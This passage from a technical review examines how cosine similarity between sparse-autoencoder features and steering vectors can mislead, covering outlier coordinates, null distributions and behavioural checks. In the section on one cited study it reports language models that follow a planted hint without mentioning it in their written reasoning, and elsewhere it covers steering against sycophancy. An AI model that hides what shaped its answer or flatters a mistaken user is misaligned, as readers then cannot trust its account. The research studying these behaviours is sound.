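where $c$ is the cosine of the decoder vectors, $\rho$ is the cosine of the two features' strengths across tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. Whatever the value of $r$, the error is at least $1 - c^2\rho^2$, so it can't be 0.25 or less unless $c\rho$ is at least 0.87. Two features with a decoder cosine of 0.7 would fail even if they fired in perfect proportion. With equal overall strength, $c = 0.9$ and $\rho = 0.9$ give an error of 0.38, which also fails.

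This error can be computed without running the later layers, and it correctly predicted the outcome at the output for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. A rule based only on cosines made 57 to 86 mistakes, even though Li had tuned its thresholds on a separate setting. The tuned threshold for decoder vectors was 0.96.

Li's results also imply that two dictionaries can span the same directions without containing the same information about when a feature is active. If two SAEs only divided up the same region differently, a combination of several features from one should be able to replace a feature of the other. But when Li fitted weighted sums of all the second SAE's features, at most 11 of the hundreds of weakly matched pairs in any setting passed. These results aren't directly comparable with those of Gerasimov and colleagues, because Li studied ReLU SAEs on vision models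 and they mostly studied Top-K SAEs on language models.

Li's test still relies on ordinary distances in the model's output. If removing a feature mainly changes the output along one dominant direction, two features can pass the test because their effects match along that direction, even if their effects differ in every other direction.

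## Comparing steering vectors

Steering vectors raise the same question as matched features: does a high cosine mean that two directions do the same thing in the model? To build a steering vector, researchers usually collect $N$ pairs of texts, in which $x_i^+$ shows a behaviour and $x_i^-$ does not. They record the stream at one layer and average the differences:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N d_i \qquad\text{with}\qquad d_i = h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-)$$

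This equals the difference between the mean activations on the positive and negative texts.

The direction also depends on the method used to compute it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) compared mean differences with directions from a logistic regression classifier trained on the same activations. The average cosine across layers was 0.94 to 0.99 in three of the four cases and 0.80 in the fourth, honesty in a Qwen model, where the honest and dishonest activations overlapped more.

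Researchers may take a high cosine between two steering vectors as a sign that two behaviours share a mechanism, or that a vector built for one task will work on another. They may take a cosine near zero as a sign that two traits are independent.

### Which outliers survive the subtraction

A coordinate that equals 100 on every token contributes nothing to the steering vector $v$, because it has the same mean in both sets of texts. Steering vectors are therefore much safer to compare than raw activations, which can have high cosines only because they share a mean.

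An outlier remains in $v$ if its average value differs between the two sets. Many outliers depend on position and punctuation, so this can happen when the positive texts are longer or contain more line breaks than the negative ones. Suppose researchers average over all tokens of a response, and each response contains one line break with a massive activation of magnitude 2,290. If the responses in one set have 100 tokens and those in the other have 125, this activation adds 22.9 to the first set's average and 18.3 to the second's. $v$ then contains a component of magnitude 4.6 that is unrelated to the behaviour.

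If two steering vectors of norm 10 both have a 5 in the same coordinate, that coordinate alone adds $5 \times 5 / (10 \times 10) = 0.25$ to their cosine similarity. If the entries have opposite signs, it subtracts 0.25, which can hide a real similarity.

Outliers can also survive the subtraction by chance. If a coordinate has a standard deviation of 50 and each mean covers 100 unrelated texts, the difference between the means has a typical error of about 7 in that coordinate. These errors are independent when two vectors are built from separate texts, but vectors that use the same negative texts, such as one set of neutral prompts, share part of the error, which raises their cosine.

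Uneven variance matters for the same reason. If the labels mean nothing and the texts are independent, the difference between the two means has covariance

$$\left(\frac{1}{n_+} + \frac{1}{n_-}\right)\Sigma$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of texts and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations. This is $\Sigma$ up to scale, so the participation ratio is the same as for single activations. More texts make the vector shorter but don't narrow the spread of its cosines.

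### Two studies that use the isotropic null

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, studied models that follow a hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning. They gave three models multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours it. Then they built steering vectors to make the models mention the hint.

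They compare the cosines between these vectors with the isotropic null, which has a standard deviation of 0.016 to 0.020, and state that anything above 0.05 exceeds three standard deviations. For the narrowest stream, with 2,560 coordinates, 0.05 is only 2.5 standard deviations. However, they don't apply this threshold in their conclusions. In Gemma-3 12B, they describe the vector for one of four cues as unaligned, although its cosines with the others are −0.13 to −0.20, or 8 to 12 standard deviations from zero. The vectors they describe as aligned have cosines of 0.49 to 0.82. These would be unusual even with the participation ratio of 43 that Reblitz-Richardson measured in OLMo-3, which implies a standard deviation of 0.15.

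A shared outlier could still produce cosines this large. The three aligned vectors come from layers 12, 15 and 41, and the unaligned one comes from layer 7. Nguyen and colleagues argue that vectors from different layers are comparable because the residual stream is additive. The layers share a basis, but early blocks write massive activations and late blocks remove them, so vectors from the layers in between can share a component that earlier vectors lack. Nguyen and colleagues observe that their unaligned vectors all come from very early layers. This is consistent with a shared outlier, but also with a concept that forms only after the first few layers.

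They also built vectors from template-written reasoning, using one middle layer of each model. The average cosine between vectors for different cues was 0.88 in Gemma-3 4B, 0.71 in Qwen-3.5 9B and 0.88 in Gemma-3 12B. Steering had almost no effect in Gemma-3 4B, so its high cosine undercuts their statement that a shared direction appears only in the model where steering works. The templates may account for some of the similarity, since any wording or punctuation that the cue-acknowledging templates share remains in the vectors after the subtraction.

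Their main conclusions rest on behaviour and don't need the null. A vector built for one cue or dataset usually worked about as well on another as the vector built for it, so the size of the effect depended mostly on where they applied the vector. But they didn't steer with random directions, so they can't rule out that many disturbances of similar size would also make Gemma-3 12B mention the cue more often.

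In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) used UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, three models that each generate text and images as tokens from the same weights. They built one vector from 100 pairs of sentences, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", and another from 100 pairs of edited images. For the sentences, they used one template and took the activation at the last token, so the effects of position and length mostly cancel.

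They first checked for anisotropy. In the middle layers of UniAR, the average cosine similarity was 0.75 between two random text activations, 0.74 between two image activations, and 0.65 between a text and an image activation. After they scaled the activations to length 1 and subtracted the midpoint between the text and image means, the averages fell to 0.17, 0.16 and −0.17. They correctly note that this centring leaves the steering vectors unchanged.

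However, the centred averages provide little information about uneven variance. Subtracting the midpoint puts the text and image means on opposite sides of the origin, which by itself makes cosines positive within each type and negative between them. To judge whether a cosine between steering vectors is surprising, we need to know how the differences vary, which these averages don't measure.

Zeng and colleagues count a cosine as above the baseline if it exceeds two standard deviations of the isotropic null, or about 0.03. Their results suggest that the null is broader. In the middle layers of Emu3.5 and Liquid, the text and image vectors for seven of the eight concepts have cosines between −0.02 and 0.09. If all of these were due to chance, their spread would be about 0.05, three times that of the isotropic null.

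With that spread, Liquid's cosines of 0.05 to 0.08 for age, cleanness, chaos and depth would be unremarkable, although the paper gives them z-scores of 3 to 5. Across UniAR and Liquid, 30 of 42 cosines exceed the threshold. Chance would account for about 11 of these instead of one, so some real similarity probably remains. UniAR's cosines of 0.47 for emotion and 0.60 for colour are above chance under either null. The steering results don't depend on the choice of null either. For every concept except left versus right, the text vector had over 80% of the image vector's effect on images in some range of layers.

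### Nulls that preserve more structure

In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared a steering vector with three kinds of random direction. The vector was computed at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B from 128 pairs of texts about sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user who is wrong. They scaled the directions so that each changed the model's predictions on neutral prompts by about the same KL divergence, then measured how far each shifted the model's preference between two answers.

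Isotropic directions preserve nothing about the activations. Directions drawn at random within the top eight principal components preserve the subspace where the activations vary most. For the sign-randomised directions, Luo and colleagues kept the original pairs but flipped the sign of each difference at random:

$$v_{\text{flip}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \epsilon_i\, d_i \qquad\text{with}\qquad \epsilon_i = \pm 1$$

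This keeps the pairs and the method of construction but removes the consistent link between the label and the direction of the difference. The real vector shifted the preference by 4.23.

| Random directions | Spread of cosines with the real vector | Cosine of at least 0.5 | 95th percentile of the effect | Larger effect than the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.014 | 0% | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
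| Top eight components | 0.338 | 7.8% | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Sign-randomised | 0.577 | 25.3% | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

The spread of 0.338 in the second row means that about 90% of the steering vector's squared length lies in just eight dimensions. The cosine between a unit vector $v$ and a random direction in a $k$-dimensional subspace has a spread equal to the length of $v$'s projection onto the subspace, divided by $\sqrt{k}$, and here $k = 8$. If other steering vectors at this layer lie in the same eight dimensions, unrelated ones would often have cosines of 0.3. Under the isotropic null, a cosine of 0.3 is 21 standard deviations from zero.

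After correction for multiple comparisons, the vector's average effect was significant at the 1% level against the isotropic and principal-component directions but not against the sign-randomised ones. Luo and colleagues also required the vector's weakest effects on individual questions to beat the random directions. The vector failed this requirement against all three families, but the researchers don't know how often a good vector would pass.

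They warn against reading too much into the real vector's failure in the test against the sign-randomised family, because many directions in that family resemble it. Four of them had a larger effect than the real vector, and all four had cosines of at least 0.80 with it. The test can still be valid if either sign of each difference would be equally likely without the concept, but it doesn't compare the vector with unrelated directions.

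They derive an estimate of the resemblance. If $u$ is the real vector scaled to length 1, the spread of the cosines is approximately

$$A = \frac{\text{rms}_i(d_i \cdot u)}{\text{rms}_i(\|d_i\|)}$$

which was 0.61 here, close to the measured 0.58. The number of pairs cancels out, so collecting more pairs doesn't help. In the extreme case where all pairs differ by the same vector, flipping signs only changes its length and possibly its sign, so every cosine is 1 or −1.

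This also explains why sign flips worked better for Huang and colleagues, who tested whether difference vectors share a direction at all. If they do, flipping signs makes their average much shorter, and the test can use that change in length. Cosine similarity ignores length, and matching the KL divergence compensates for it.

### Does cosine predict steering success?

Steering seems to be more reliable for behaviours whose training differences $d_i$ point in more similar directions. Braun (2025) found this in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about the model's behaviour and personality. Braun measured similarity as the average cosine between each $d_i$ and the steering vector, which is closely related to $A$. The sign-randomised null is therefore likely to be least informative for the vectors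 that steer most reliably.

The cosine between two different steering vectors is a weaker predictor. Zeng and colleagues compared it with "recovery", the effect of the transferred vector divided by the effect of the vector built for that type of output. Across all models and both directions of transfer, the rank correlation between cosine and recovery was 0.38. The table shows each case separately and adds the correlation between cosine and the transferred vector's undivided effect.

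| Model | Transfer | Correlation with recovery | Correlation with the vector's own effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAR | Text to image | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| UniAR | Image to text | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Emu3.5 | Text to image | −0.27 | 0.42 |
| Emu3.5 | Image to text | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| Liquid | Text to image | −0.12 | 0.32 |
| Liquid | Image to text | 0.69 | 0.35 |

Three correlations with recovery are statistically significant, but only the one for text to image in UniAR remains significant without the division. Much of the relation for Emu3.5 and Liquid therefore seems to come from differences in how well the other vector worked. The 21 points in each correlation come from only seven concepts, each tested at three ranges of layers, so they are not independent.

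Steering vectors with a low cosine can still have similar effects. In the middle layers of Emu3.5, the text and image vectors for emotion have a cosine of 0.09, yet the text vector steered images slightly better than the image vector did. Nguyen and colleagues found that vectors optimised by gradient descent were nearly perpendicular to difference-of-means vectors (cosines within 0.04 of zero) but had similar effects.

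The second example is weaker than it sounds because those cosines come from a setting where the difference-of-means vector for Gemma-3 12B raised the rate of mentioning the cue by only 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of 9. The clear effects, 24 to 28 points for all four construction methods, come from a different dataset.

To measure how the effect changes with the cosine, Luo and colleagues grouped all 960 random directions by their cosine with the real steering vector.

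| Average cosine with the real vector | Average effect, relative to the real vector |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

The effect clearly increases with the cosine, but far from proportionally. Directions perpendicular to the real vector still had over a quarter of its effect, so part of the effect isn't specific to this direction. Directions with a cosine of 0.3 had almost three quarters of the effect, probably in part because the KL divergence was matched. A direction whose other components hardly affect predictions gets a larger multiplier, which also strengthens the component it shares with the real vector.

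These figures come from one behaviour at one layer of one model, and the groups mix different kinds of random direction. But Zeng and colleagues found a similar result when they averaged a text vector with a random direction of equal length. The new vector's cosine with the original must have been about 0.7, yet the average effect on text fell only from 0.56 to 0.50. Two vectors with a moderate cosine can therefore have nearly the same effect on behaviour.

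### Checking a single comparison

Researchers comparing two steering vectors should first split their cosine into one term per coordinate, as Timkey and van Schijndel did for activations, and look for large terms. For example, if two vectors of length 10 have a cosine of 0.30 and both have a 5 in one coordinate, that coordinate contributes 0.25, and the cosine between the remaining parts is only 0.07. Researchers should then repeat the calculation with principal components of the activations, to catch a dominant direction that is spread over many coordinates. If a few terms dominate, they can compare the length, punctuation and token positions of the positive and negative texts, and rebuild the vectors from texts that match in these respects.

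Sampling noise can also lower the cosine. To measure it, researchers can divide the pairs into random halves, build a vector from each half and compute the cosine $r$ between them. If the errors in the two halves are independent, the cosine between the full vector and its noise-free version is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2r}{1+r}}$$

For $r = 0.6$ this is 0.87. Two steering vectors with this reliability would have a cosine of only about 0.75 even if their true directions were identical. Zeng and colleagues found split-half cosines of at least 0.91 for most vectors and 0.45 to 0.84 for the exceptions, which include Liquid's image vector for emotion. Even at 0.45, noise would reduce a cosine by only about a fifth, so it can't explain the cosine of 0.02 between Liquid's text and image vectors for emotion. But a high split-half cosine doesn't rule out an outlier, because a difference in length or punctuation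 affects both halves alike.

The null distribution should come from vectors built in the same way as the ones being compared. With many concepts, researchers can compute cosines between vectors for unrelated concepts, using the same layer, token positions and prompt format. For cross-modal steering, they could compare the text vector for emotion with the image vector for size. With few concepts, they can draw random directions using the measured covariance of the differences. They can also use sign-randomised pairs, but Luo and colleagues recommend reporting $A$ and the distribution of cosines alongside them.

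Only a behavioural test can show whether the two vectors do the same thing. Researchers can apply each vector to the other's task, scale both to produce the same KL divergence on neutral prompts, and include random directions as a control. They also need test cases that distinguish the intended behaviour from simpler ones. Luo and colleagues tested their anti-sycophancy vectors on 64 facts, each with one prompt in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. In all four combinations of two models and two scoring methods, the vectors raised the score when the user was wrong, but in three of them they lowered it when the user was right. Those vectors seem to make the model contradict the user whether or not the user is mistaken.

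To check whether a shared outlier matters for behaviour, researchers can set that coordinate to zero in both steering vectors, match the KL divergence again and repeat the test. If both vectors work as well as before, the coordinate's 0.25 contribution to their cosine similarity was irrelevant to their effect on behaviour.
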